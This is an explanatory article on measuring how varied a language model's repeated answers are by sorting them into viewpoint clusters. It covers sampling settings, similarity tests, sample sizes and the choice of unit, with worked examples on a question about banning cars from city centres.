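# Grouping a language model's repeated answers by viewpoint to measure their diversity

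## What the method does and the ideas it uses

Grouping a language model's repeated answers by viewpoint is a way to measure how varied the model's output is. A researcher asks the model the same open-ended question many times, and each complete response is an *answer*. The researcher then identifies each answer's *viewpoint*, which is the position or central idea it states, whatever its wording, and puts answers that share a viewpoint into one *cluster*. The number of clusters and their sizes measure the diversity of the answers. Researchers also use the clusters to judge whether a model is consistent, and as a starting point for checking whether the facts it cites change from answer to answer.

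### Why one answer is not enough

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To produce text, the software picks one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, gets new probabilities from the model and picks again. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose among tens of thousands of them.)

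The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The model therefore assigns some probability to every possible answer, and the user reads one answer drawn from that distribution. An early token, such as an opening "Yes", can determine much of the rest because every later token depends on it.

People who see only one output from a language model tend to read too much into it. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended work. One complained that a single output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Another recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare cases. Reif and colleagues also give the example of "Elara Voss", a name that appears in no public record before 2023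 but that models produce surprisingly often when a user asks for a fictional character. The name seems fine in a single response, so the repetition shows only over many requests.

Two settings change how the draw works. *Temperature* is a number T by which the software divides the model's raw score for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T), where uᵢ is the raw score of token i.

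In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example with four words, the top word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature T = 1, 0.59 at T = 0.5 and 0.95 at T = 0.1. At T = 10 it drops to 0.27, close to an even split. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the top token, so the same model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question, and there are no differing answers to group.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced *top-p sampling* (also called nucleus sampling) in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). The software keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9, the toy model keeps *all*, *the* and *your* (0.92 together) and drops *that*. The probabilities of the three remaining tokens become about 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The method discards very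 improbable tokens because, although each is rarely picked, together they are picked often enough to spoil a text.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 on 100 open-ended questions and found a negligible effect on the spread of opinions. Temperature acts on the next token, and much of the variation it adds at these settings is probably in wording.

### Telling whether two answers mean the same

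Since wording varies so freely, the method needs some test of sameness that ignores it. Researchers mostly use two.

The first test starts from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text. Boyd and Syed (2025), in *Embeddings*, describe the goal as fidelity: two lists should lie close together if, and only if, the texts are similar. They add that closeness is a quantity and similarity is a human judgement, a caution worth keeping in mind whenever a computer does the grouping. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two embeddings a and b point in the same direction:

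cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings are longer lists, often of a thousand numbers or more. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, report a median of about 0.11 for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts. For pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, the median is 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.7 between two answers to the same question doesn't show that they agree.

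The other test is *mutual entailment*, which two statements pass if each implies the other. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduce it in *Semantic Uncertainty* with the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France", which pass. A launch "on 1 October 1998" and a launch "in 1998" fail, because the full date implies the year but not vice versa. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report that their software put these two answers in separate clusters, although the difference probably did not matter for the question.

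*Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues from such cases that entailment is too strict a test, because it gives only a yes or no and a little extra correct detail can turn a yes into a no. Cosine similarity instead measures how similar two answers are, but grouping answers this way requires choosing a cut-off.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?" 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and finds five viewpoints among the answers.

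| Viewpoint | What the answers state | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased ban | Close the centre to private cars in stages as public transport improves, with exemptions for disabled people and deliveries | 13 | 65% |
| Charge instead | Keep the centre open, but make drivers pay to enter | 3 | 15% |
| Full ban now | Close the centre to all private cars at once, for clean air and safe streets | 2 | 10% |
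| No ban | Leave access as it is, because a ban would hurt shops and people who depend on a car | 1 | 5% |
| Let residents decide | No single policy suits every city, so each should hold a local vote | 1 | 5% |

A person who asked only once would most likely have received the phased ban and could easily have taken it for the model's settled position, but they might instead have received "no ban".

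### Three readings of the same answers

*Diversity*, the reading that gives the method its name, covers both how many viewpoints there are and how evenly the answers are spread over them. The table in the invented case has five viewpoints, but 13 of the 20 answers share one viewpoint, and two viewpoints have only one answer each. A table with four answers in each row would also have five viewpoints, so reporting only the count hides how uneven the spread is.

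Researchers often call strong lopsidedness *mode collapse*. A mode is a peak in a distribution, an outcome that turns up more often than its neighbours, such as "Elara Voss". In mode collapse, a model's answers pile up on one or a few modes even though the question has many good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for one model repeating itself and for different models converging on the same ideas. The word "collapse" suggests that the model's answers were once more varied, but twenty answers from one model on one day can only show that they are concentrated now.

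*Consistency* is the share of answer pairs that agree. Twenty answers make 190 pairs. The 13 phased-ban answers form 78 agreeing pairs, the three for charging form 3, and the two for a full ban form 1, for a total of 82 out of 190, or 43%. If each row had four answers, only 30 pairs (16%) would agree. Consistency and diversity are calculated from the same counts, and as one rises, the other tends to fall, so a set of answers cannot score high on both.

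*Factual drift* is a change in factual statements between answers to the same question. The table cannot show it. For example, six of the 13 phased-ban answers might cite the fall in traffic after a particular city closed its centre, with three giving a figure of 15%, two 30% and one 45%. All six would be in the same cluster and agree about policy, but at most one of the three figures can be right. To find drift, someone has to compare the facts within each cluster one by one.

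### When a wide spread is a merit

For some questions, any variation in a model's answers is a fault. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Seeing both answers doesn't make a reader better informed. On the car question, by contrast, informed people disagree because they weigh clean air, trade and convenience differently, and a model that always gives the same recommendation leaves out most of that disagreement.

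Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide tasks into eight types that differ in what variety is useful. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. A mathematics problem allows different routes to the same result, and a request for advice or an opinion calls for different views. To test the scheme, they had 22 people label pairs of answers as the same or different. Half worked from the scheme and half from a general instruction, and the two groups largely agreed (a correlation of 0.90). The study was small and used only answers from GPT-4o, but it suggests that the categories match differences readers notice anyway.

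Models' answers also seem to vary more when the question allows more variation. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes eight runs of DeepSeek on the same 44 questions about one scientific paper. The average cosine similarity between runs was 0.921 for factual questions such as the publication reference, 0.750 for questions about what data the paper used, and 0.664 over all questions, with answers to evaluative questions varying more. These results cover only one model and one paper, and answers with similar text can still contain different numbers.

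Whether varied answers are desirable depends on the user's purpose as well as the question. Several of the researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed use models to generate artificial data, and they considered uniform output a serious problem. Those who build systems for end users saw randomness as a liability. For example, a council that asks an assistant for a policy brief on car bans may reasonably object if the recommendation depends on chance, but someone collecting arguments for a debate would welcome the same variety.

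Agreement among the answers does not prove that they are true either. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch errors a model makes every time, such as a common misconception it learned in training.

### How the method developed

Grouping answers by meaning began as a way to catch unreliable answers. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when a user could trust a model's answer to a factual question. Existing measures treated "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so a model looked unsure when only its phrasing varied. Kuhn and colleagues merged answers that entail each other, measured the spread over the merged groups, and called this spread semantic entropy. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues extended the work to paragraph-length biographies. They first broke these into single claims, since two long passages may agree on some points and differ on others.

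Also in 2023, Hayati, Lee and colleagues began counting the different perspectives a model can produce on subjective statements, in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?* When the goal is variety, the warning sign is few clusters rather than many, as it is in error detection.

In 2025, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from more than 70 models and reported heavy repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that conclusion in September 2026, largely over what the answers should be compared with. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many meanings a small set of answers has missed, a problem borrowed from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species a small sample has missed. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (November 2026) replaces the entailment test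 in the grouping step with distances between embeddings.

### The steps in order

Yao's study goes through most of the procedure, so its choices serve here as illustrations.

1. Choose the question, fix the model and its settings, and collect the answers. In the simplest set-up Yao drew 20 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Decide what counts as a viewpoint. Yao had a second model extract every separate opinion from each answer, so that one answer could contribute several. The car-ban table allows one viewpoint per answer.
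3. Sort the answers, or the opinions, into clusters. Yao used embeddings and a cosine cut-off of 0.65.
4. Turn the clusters into numbers, such as how many there are and what share the largest one takes.
5. Judge whether the range is narrow, which requires something to compare it with.
6. Compare models or prompts, if that is the aim, on equal terms. Larger sets of opinions tend to yield more clusters, so Yao cut them down to the size of the smallest before counting.
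7. Judge consistency from how often the answers agree.
8. Check the facts separately. Yao's extraction step discards factual statements, so clusters built that way contain no trace of drift.
9. Work out what the numbers support, given the question and the choices made along the way.

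## Choosing the question and collecting the answers

A good question for this method has several answers that an informed person could defend. Researchers often take questions from logs of real chatbot use, because invented ones may not resemble what users ask. Yao started with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that people shared in return for free access. Yao kept English questions that allow more than one reasonable position, invite a value judgement and make sense without an outside document. After filtering by keyword and length, Yao picked the final 100 by hand to balance ten categories. Only three of the 100 are requests for a recommendation, so the results may not apply to everyday requests such as which laptop to buy.

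Researchers should also choose their questions before they see any answers. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance and asked 15 models for a metaphor about each. One topic was time, which Jiang and colleagues had used for their best-known example of repetition. Individual models' answers varied least for time, so that topic makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

Before collecting answers to a new question, a simple check is to write down two or three positions that informed people hold on it. If that is hard, the question probably has one right answer.

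### How the wording limits the answers

A question can pass these filters and still be loaded. One of Yao's examples is "State in-depth reasons why capitalism is inefficient and harmful." A model that follows this instruction will never defend capitalism, so its answers can differ only in their criticisms. Another example is a request for the pros and cons of totalitarian and democratic regimes, which invites an overview that takes no side. Real users do ask such questions, which is a reason to keep them, but the answers can't show which side a model takes when the question doesn't steer it.

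In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) separated the issue from the request around it so that they could control the slant. They collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of chatbot logs, used simple rules and a GPT-4 classifier to narrow these to about 32,000 on political matters, and extracted 212 issues from them. Four graduate students turned the writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a blank and deleting slanted words. They left everything else alone, including spelling mistakes. For example, a request for "a positive poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for "a poeem" about the blank. Each template can be filled with each issue in a neutral form ("capitalism"), a positive form ("capitalism being good") or a negative form ("capitalism being bad").

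With neutral wording, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's answers fell under a single negative label on 44 of the 212 issues, and adding "being bad" to the wording raised that number to 197. Answers to a loaded question therefore mainly show that the model follows instructions.

Requests for an overview produce *multi-view answers*, which set out several viewpoints instead of committing to one. Some models give such answers without being asked. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of 750 answers offered several to choose from, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. The 750 answers compared time to 37 different things, but 26 of these appeared only in multi-view answers. A prompt that invites multi-view answers will lengthen the list of viewpoints without showing that the model would ever choose most of them.

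For the car-ban question from the invented example, small changes in wording would allow quite different sets of answers:

| Wording | What the answers can contain |
|---|---|
| Should cities ban private cars from their centres? | Positions for, against and in between, all centred on a ban |
| Why should cities ban private cars from their centres? | Reasons for a ban |
| What are the arguments for and against a ban? | Overviews, most of them probably neutral |
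| What should cities do about private cars in their centres? | Any policy, including some that a question about bans would not bring up |
| Should cities ban private cars from their centres? Give one recommendation. | One position per answer, including from models that would normally hedge |

Some wording changes matter less. In their paper, Jiang and colleagues give the prompt as a request for a metaphor "about" time, but their prompt file has "involving". Schaeffer and colleagues tested both wordings on the same 13 models and found close agreement on most measures. They could run this check only because the file preserved the exact text, which is a good reason to publish the exact prompt.

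### Three ways to collect the answers

The simplest design, used for the car-ban table, is to send one fixed prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. The share of answers in a cluster then estimates how likely a user who types that prompt is to receive that cluster's viewpoint.

A second design varies the wording, or the *persona*, a description of the person the model is asked to answer as. Röttger and colleagues put each issue into 1,000 of their templates and drew five answers to each resulting prompt. Varying the wording is closer to real use, since users don't all type the same sentence. But each viewpoint's share of the answers is then an average over the wordings, so it depends on which ones the researcher included.

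Suppose that "no ban" makes up 5% of answers to the neutral car question and 45% of answers to a version that mentions struggling shops. Collecting half the answers from each version would give an expected share of 25%, which is not what users of either version get. It would also change the chance of finding the viewpoint. Twenty answers to the neutral version have a 64% chance of including "no ban" at least once, compared with 99.8% for ten answers to each version.

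A proposal called "opinion fuzzing" would extend this design by varying the model, the wording and the persona together, then checking which of them changes the answers. That seems a good way to explore a question, as long as every answer is labeled with the combination that produced it. Without the labels, nobody can tell whether the variety comes from a model's views or from the prompts.

In the third design, the researcher asks the model for a list, or keeps asking for more answers, within one conversation. The model has its earlier answers in context and tends not to repeat them. Twenty items from one conversation therefore count as a single sample, however many viewpoints they contain. The number of distinct viewpoints estimates how many the model can produce when asked for many. Each viewpoint's share of the items means very little, because common and rare viewpoints each appear about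 once.

Yao's experiments show how much the design alone can change the result. In one condition, the model answered and then twice received the follow-up "What else do you think about this topic?" For all seven models, this produced more spread-out opinions than single requests did. In another condition, five personas held a three-round group discussion. On average, 79% of the opinion clusters from one of these two designs had no match in the other. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, since about 30% of clusters had no match even between two random halves of the opinions from single requests, but that leaves about half of the clusters as a difference between the designs.

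Viewpoint counts from different designs aren't directly comparable. The same model could produce five viewpoints in 20 separate answers, nine across 20 paraphrased prompts and 14 in a list of 20.

### Settings to fix and write down

Most studies report temperature and top-p, but users of several leading models can no longer set them. Anthropic tells developers to omit both for Claude Fable 5.2. For the previous version, temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to the AWS page *Claude Fable 5.1*. A user-made table on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists the company's reasoning models as generally accepting neither. GPT-5.2 is an exception when its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra has no "none" setting, according to EvoLink, a reseller of model access, so its temperature is probably fixed too.

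The worst case is a model that accepts a temperature setting but ignores it. Claude Sonnet 5 does this, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A researcher who compares temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 on that model gets two samples from the same setting, with no error message, and might conclude that temperature has no effect.

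Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still let researchers choose the temperature freely, but high values can make the answers unusable. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, compared six models' ratings of emotions with people's ratings. At a temperature of 2.0, the open-weight model Qwen produced gibberish. At 1.5, the open-weight models broke the required format so often that the researchers lost over 70% of the answers.

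Researchers therefore often can't use identical settings across models. Schaeffer and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9, except on the six Anthropic models, where they left top-p unset because the company advises against setting both. Yao used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 1.0, except on Kimi K2.5, where they were 0.6 and 0.95. When researchers can't control a setting, the accurate entry in the methods section is "provider's default". The default is the right choice for many purposes anyway, because it is what most users get.

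*Reasoning effort* controls how much working a model does before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels and defaults to "high". Users can't switch its reasoning off, and the model determines when and how much to reason. GPT-6 Sol defaults to "medium", according to EvoLink. Two models on their default settings may therefore differ in effort as well as in views. Yao switched reasoning off on Grok and Qwen, so those results may not hold for the same models with reasoning on.

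The *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. Yao's baseline was "You are a helpful assistant." A company's chat app usually adds a much longer one, so answers collected through the programming interface may differ from those in the app. With web search on, the answers also depend partly on the pages the model finds that day, and a new article could shift all of them at once. It is better to switch search off unless it is the subject of the study.

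A model's name does not always identify its version. Yao's record for DeepSeek gives the version identifier as "deepseek-chat", which contains no version number, so the request dates (mid-March to late April 2026) are an important part of the record. Providers may also retire models during a study. They retired two of Schaeffer and colleagues' 15 models between the main collection and the check on "involving", so the check used the remaining 13. A model's answers may change over days even if its name stays the same, so it is best to collect all the answers to be compared in the same period, interleaving the models or prompts.

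Longer answers can hold more viewpoints. Yao capped answers at 4,096 tokens and extracted an average of 338 opinions from each set of 20 answers, or about 17 per answer. A lower cap would probably have produced fewer. Researchers should record the cap and count the answers it cut off, since answers often state their conclusion at the end.

Researchers need a rule for handling refusals before they start collecting answers. Röttger and colleagues put refusals in their own class and found that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused on one issue under neutral wording and on 24 under positive wording. If 10 of 50 answers are refusals and 26 state the same viewpoint, the top share is 52% of all answers or 65% of the 40 that aren't refusals. Either figure is acceptable if the researcher states which one it is. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes an option that passes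 a declined request to another model. A researcher who uses it has to log which model gave each answer to avoid mixing two models in the sample.

A usable record for the car question might read: "Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's API, 3 December 2026; no system prompt; effort high; search off; temperature and top-p at provider's default; cap 4,096 tokens; 60 requests, 1 refusal, no answers cut off; no fallback model."

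### How many answers to collect

Suppose a viewpoint has a true share p, so that each new answer states it with probability p. One answer misses it with probability 1 − p. If the answers are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

probability of seeing the viewpoint at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True share | 10 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers | Answers needed for 95% |
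|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% | 299 |

The last column is close to 3/p, a handy rule for small shares.

The researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed often looked at five to ten outputs. A sample of ten would miss a viewpoint that appears in 5% of a model's answers about six times in ten. Yao's 20 answers per question would include it about two times in three, and the 50 that Jiang and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues drew from each model would include it nine times in ten. With 1,000 answers, a viewpoint with a 0.3% share has a 95% chance of appearing. Röttger and colleagues collected 5,000 answers per issue and framing, but spread them over 1,000 templates, so their sample doesn't describe the answers to any single prompt in such detail.

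In the car-ban table, "no ban" and "let residents decide" each appeared once in 20 answers. If the true share of each is 5%, a new set of 20 would include both only about 40% of the time. Most repeats of the study would therefore produce a shorter list of viewpoints, even though the model was the same.

Estimating how often a viewpoint comes up takes more answers than finding that it exists. The phased ban came up in 13 of 20 answers, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true share between about 43% and 82%. At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens, generating 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each costs $25, plus the cost of the reasoning. Sorting the answers and checking the sorting is likely to take more effort than generating them.

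Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried to find a sufficient sample size by experiment. They had the models rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly a person who had done poorly on an important test would express closeness to others, because they expected this prompt to produce varied ratings. They collected 300 ratings per model and persona, leaving out Qwen. From each pool of 300 they drew two random samples of size n, with replacement, and used a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether one tended to have higher ratings than the other. They did this 20 times for each n from 10 to 200, in steps of 10. They called the ratings stable at the smallest n where none of the 20 comparisons gave a significant difference (p < 0.05). This n averaged 190, which they used throughout the study.

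That figure is weak evidence for a sample size of 190. Both samples come from the same pool, so any difference between them is due to chance, and a test at the 5% level will flag about 5% of such pairs at any n. The probability that all 20 comparisons pass is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, whether n is 10 or 200. Under the rule as stated, the first pass should come at around n = 30. If the rule also requires every larger n to pass, the threshold will usually be near the top of the range tested, as 190 is. The test also used ratings with six possible values, whereas free-text answers can contain any number of rare viewpoints. A comparison of high and low ratings wouldn't detect that one of these was missing.

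The number of answers to collect depends on the smallest share that matters. A researcher needs about 60 answers to find viewpoints that one user in 20 would receive, but 20 or 30 can be enough to tell whether a single viewpoint dominates. If new viewpoints still appear in the last ten answers, the list is probably incomplete, and statistical estimators can give an idea of how much is missing.

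## Deciding what counts as a viewpoint

The researcher has to decide which part of each answer to compare. An answer to the car question has a stance, a main idea, one or more reasons and often a dozen smaller opinions. A model's answers can agree on one of these and differ on another, so how diverse they look depends largely on which part the researcher compares.

### Four possible units

The *stance* is for, against or neutral. The *main idea* is what the answer concludes or recommends, and the table of 20 car-ban answers uses this unit. The *reason* is the main justification the answer gives for its conclusion. A *separate opinion* is any claim that a reader could accept or reject on its own.

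Here are two invented answers to the question "Should cities ban private cars from their centres?"

Answer A: "This is a complicated issue, but yes, in stages. Traffic fumes make people in city centres ill. Cities should close these streets to private cars as public transport improves, and disabled drivers should be exempt. A sudden ban would be unfair to commuters who have no other way in. Start by publishing a map of the first streets to close."

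Answer B: "Yes. Traffic fumes make people in city centres ill. Cities should close their centres to all private cars now, because a slow ban gives opponents time to stop it. Many cities already have pedestrian streets."

| Unit | Answer A | Answer B | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | For | For | 1 |
| Main idea | Phased ban | Full ban now | 2 |
| Reason | Health | Health | 1 |
| Separate opinions | Fumes cause illness; close in stages; exempt disabled drivers; a sudden ban is unfair | Fumes cause illness; close at once; a slow ban helps opponents | 6 |

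The units can't be ordered neatly from coarse to fine, because these two answers share a reason but differ on what to do, while other pairs might recommend the same policy for different reasons.

Recoding the earlier table of 20 answers by stance also changes the result. The 13 answers for a phased ban and the two for a full ban become 15 "for" answers. The three for charging drivers and the one for no ban become "against", and "let residents decide" becomes neutral. The top share (the fraction of answers in the largest cluster) rises from 65% to 75%, and the proportion of agreeing pairs rises from 43% to 58%. The "against" cluster now combines three proposals to reduce traffic with one to leave it unchanged.

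The unit also limits how high the count can go. Twenty answers can contain at most three stances, and at most 20 main ideas if each answer has one, but they can contain any number of separate opinions. In Yao's simplest set-up, the opinions in 20 DeepSeek answers to a question formed an average of 114 clusters. Most of the gap between that figure and the five viewpoints in the car-ban table probably comes from the difference in unit rather than greater variety.

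Tarvirdians, Lorena and Oertel (2026), in *How Different, or Different How?*, coded 364 viewpoints on hunting from a debate website in two ways. The first was a single score from "strongly against" to "strongly for", which allows five positions. The second coded each viewpoint as for, against or neutral on each of five concepts, which allows 243 combinations, of which 35 occurred. Two texts with the same overall score could object to different things about hunting.

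People found the finer coding hard to reproduce. After reading and discussing five viewpoints, participants labelled one of them on all five concepts. They got 44% of the labels right in one group and 49% in the other, compared with 33% expected from guessing. They were untrained, and the concepts included "outdoor activity" and "good", so the task may have been harder than necessary, but a coding that readers can't apply reliably is still a poor basis for counting viewpoints.

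The best unit depends on the purpose of the study. Stance suits a study of political slant, but it requires a proposition to be for or against, and "What should cities do about private cars?" doesn't contain one. The main idea is a sensible default because it is what a user is most likely to take away. Reasons matter more to someone preparing for a debate, and separate opinions matter more to someone who wants a list of everything the model brings up.

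It helps to tell whoever compares the answers what kind of difference to look for. Jain and colleagues told three models to look for different "views or perspectives" in answers that gave advice or opinions, and each model matched the majority human verdict on all 15 pairs. An automatic classifier from *NoveltyBench* (2025), which treats two answers as different only if the difference would matter to a user who has already seen one of them, had a correlation of only 0.51 with the same verdicts. Fifteen pairs is a small test, though, and "views or perspectives" doesn't specify which of the four units to count.

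### Extracting separate opinions

Stances and main ideas are usually easy to find by reading an answer once. Separate opinions are too numerous for that, so researchers have a second model list them. Yao's procedure has four steps:

1. Give the extracting model the question and one complete answer, with the temperature at zero to keep the output as repeatable as possible.
2. Ask for every claim that someone could agree or disagree with, including judgements, claims about cause and effect, and statements about what people should do.
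3. Exclude plain facts, practical instructions, self-descriptions, pleasantries and empty hedges such as "It's complex".
4. Split sentences that make several claims, and make each opinion understandable on its own while keeping the original wording as far as possible.

For answer A, this removes the remark that the issue is complicated and the advice to publish a map. For answer B, it removes the fact about pedestrian streets. The phrase "these streets" in answer A has to become "streets in city centres" so that the opinion makes sense on its own.

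Some of these decisions are debatable. "Traffic fumes make people ill" stays because it is a claim about cause and effect, but another researcher might reasonably call it a fact. Excluding it would leave the two car-ban answers with five different opinions instead of six, and none in common. The rule on instructions can also remove viewpoints. If the question is how to ask for a pay rise, the practical advice is the viewpoint, and the extractor would discard it.

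Yao's instructions also fail to distinguish opinions the answer endorses from those it only reports. An extractor might take the sentence "Shopkeepers fear that a ban would drive customers away" and list "A ban would drive customers away" as one of the model's own opinions.

Yao checked 398 extracted opinions against the answers they came from and judged 98.2% of them correct. A separate model judged 98.4% of a larger set correct. These figures show that the extractor rarely lists something it shouldn't, but they don't measure how many opinions it misses. To measure that, a person would have to list the opinions in some answers before seeing the extractor's list.

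Yao also ran the extraction three times on 50 responses. On average, two runs shared about 95% of the distinct opinions they found between them. The extraction is therefore repeatable with one model, but a different model produces different lists. In a pilot, DeepSeek found 12 to 13 opinions per response, while GPT-5.4-mini split sentences more finely and found about 16. DeepSeek's lists overlapped with those of another model, Kimi, by only 57% on average.

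Even so, DeepSeek's and Kimi's lists ranked 20 experimental conditions by diversity in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.986). Comparisons made with a single extractor can therefore be sound even when another extractor would give different counts, but researchers shouldn't compare counts from different extractors.

### An early attempt: grouping the values behind opinions

In the 2023 first version of their study, Hayati and colleagues used a shortened form of the reason. They asked models for as many opinions as possible on a statement, each with a stance, an explanation and a few *criteria*, which are words or short phrases naming what matters to the person holding the opinion. For "It's okay to have privacy", the criteria might be "autonomy" for an opinion that agrees and "transparency" for one that disagrees.

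The same criterion can support opposite stances, so Hayati and colleagues counted the criteria for each stance separately. In one of their examples, "security" supports privacy because privacy protects sensitive matters, but it also counts against privacy because surveillance can keep people safe. GPT-4 then grouped criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", and they used the number of groups as their measure of diversity.

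Researchers tested when a model runs out of new perspectives by starting with one opinion and having GPT-4 add more in steps, up to 20 per statement. For statements about social norms, the opinions fell into about eight groups of criteria on the agreeing side and seven on the disagreeing side. Claims from an online debate forum had a median of seven groups on each side. Judgements about whether a text was hate speech produced only four or five groups per label, while continuations of a story produced about 20 in total.

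With a cap of 20 opinions, these numbers may not be upper limits. Some of the curves were still rising at the end, and Hayati and colleagues expected more story continuations to add more groups. GPT-4 could also see its earlier opinions, so the counts measure what it can produce on request.

They then paid crowd workers to write at least three opinions for each side:

| Statements | Side | Groups from people | Groups from GPT-4 |
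|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | Agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms | Disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims | Agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Debate claims | Disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

One person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two people were generally enough to match it. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-4 supplied criteria for its own opinions as it wrote them but had to work out the criteria for people's opinions afterwards. The human data also look a little unreliable. In one printed example, the opinions labelled as agreeing that a child's failure at school is the parents' fault are actually arguments against that claim.

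Two annotators examined 1,159 of the groups and accepted about 81% on average. The errors included a group that joined "distractions" with "concentration", which are close to opposites, and one that joined mental with physical health. GPT-4's instructions may have encouraged loose grouping, since one of their examples groups "acceptance" with "security" and "safety".

The annotators judged only whether the words within a group belonged together, so the check couldn't detect groups that should have been merged. A program that put every word in its own group would have scored 100% and made the count far too high. A fair check would also have annotators judge pairs of words from different groups.

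### When stances shift and arguments recur

Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024) measured both stances and reasons in *LLM Tropes*. They collected 156,240 responses from six models to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. Each model answered every proposition under 420 prompts, which combined 21 persona options with 20 versions of the instruction. Some prompts made the model choose an answer on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and others let it answer freely.

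The persona often changed the stance in the forced-choice answers. The model Mixtral's answers moved to far-left or far-right positions when the prompt specified them.

To identify the reasons given in about 70,000 open-ended answers, Wright and colleagues split the answers into sentences and grouped sentences with similar embeddings. They then used a model to discard groups that contained no justification. This left 584 recurring arguments, which they call *tropes*. On social questions, 32 tropes appeared under far-left, mainstream and far-right personas, and another 79 appeared under two of the three. One of the 32 was that marijuana is less harmful than some legal substances and has medical benefits.

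Counting stances would therefore have shown large differences between personas, while counting arguments would have shown a good deal of repetition. But the format may explain part of this contrast, because the shifting stances were forced choices and the repeated arguments came from free answers. Llama 3, for example, tended to agree with propositions when forced to choose but disagreed more when answering freely.

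Wright and colleagues also grouped supporting and opposing answers separately, so the overlap probably means that left-wing and right-wing personas often took the same side for the same reason, not that a model used the same argument to support opposite conclusions.

Their procedure removed 95% of the sentences, including all those in groups of fewer than ten. That makes sense for finding recurring arguments, but it would be a bad way to count viewpoints because it would discard the rare ones.

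### Answers that state several viewpoints

All four units become harder to apply to multi-view answers. Suppose that 10 of 20 answers recommend a phased ban, and the other 10 describe a phased ban, a charge and no ban without choosing between them. A researcher could treat them in three ways:

| Rule | Viewpoints found | Share of the phased ban |
|---|---|---|
| Count every viewpoint mentioned | 3 | 100% of answers, or 50% of the 40 mentions |
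| Count only the endorsed viewpoint | 1 | 100% of the 10 answers that endorse one |
| Use a "several views" category | 1, plus the category | 50% of answers, with the other 50% in "several views" |

Counting every mention shows which viewpoints users read about. However, a model can score as more diverse by writing long overviews, and each viewpoint's share depends on whether the researcher divides by the number of answers or the number of mentions. Counting only endorsements shows which viewpoints the model recommends, but can leave out a large part of the sample. Putting overviews in a separate category keeps all the answers and shows how often the model avoids choosing, but hides which viewpoints the overviews contain.

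The choice of what counts as a viewpoint can affect measured diversity more than anything else in the analysis. When Schaeffer and colleagues excluded answers that expressed more than one view from their set of metaphors about time, the effective number of viewpoints (the number of equally common viewpoints that would give the same spread) fell from 6.23 to 1.86.

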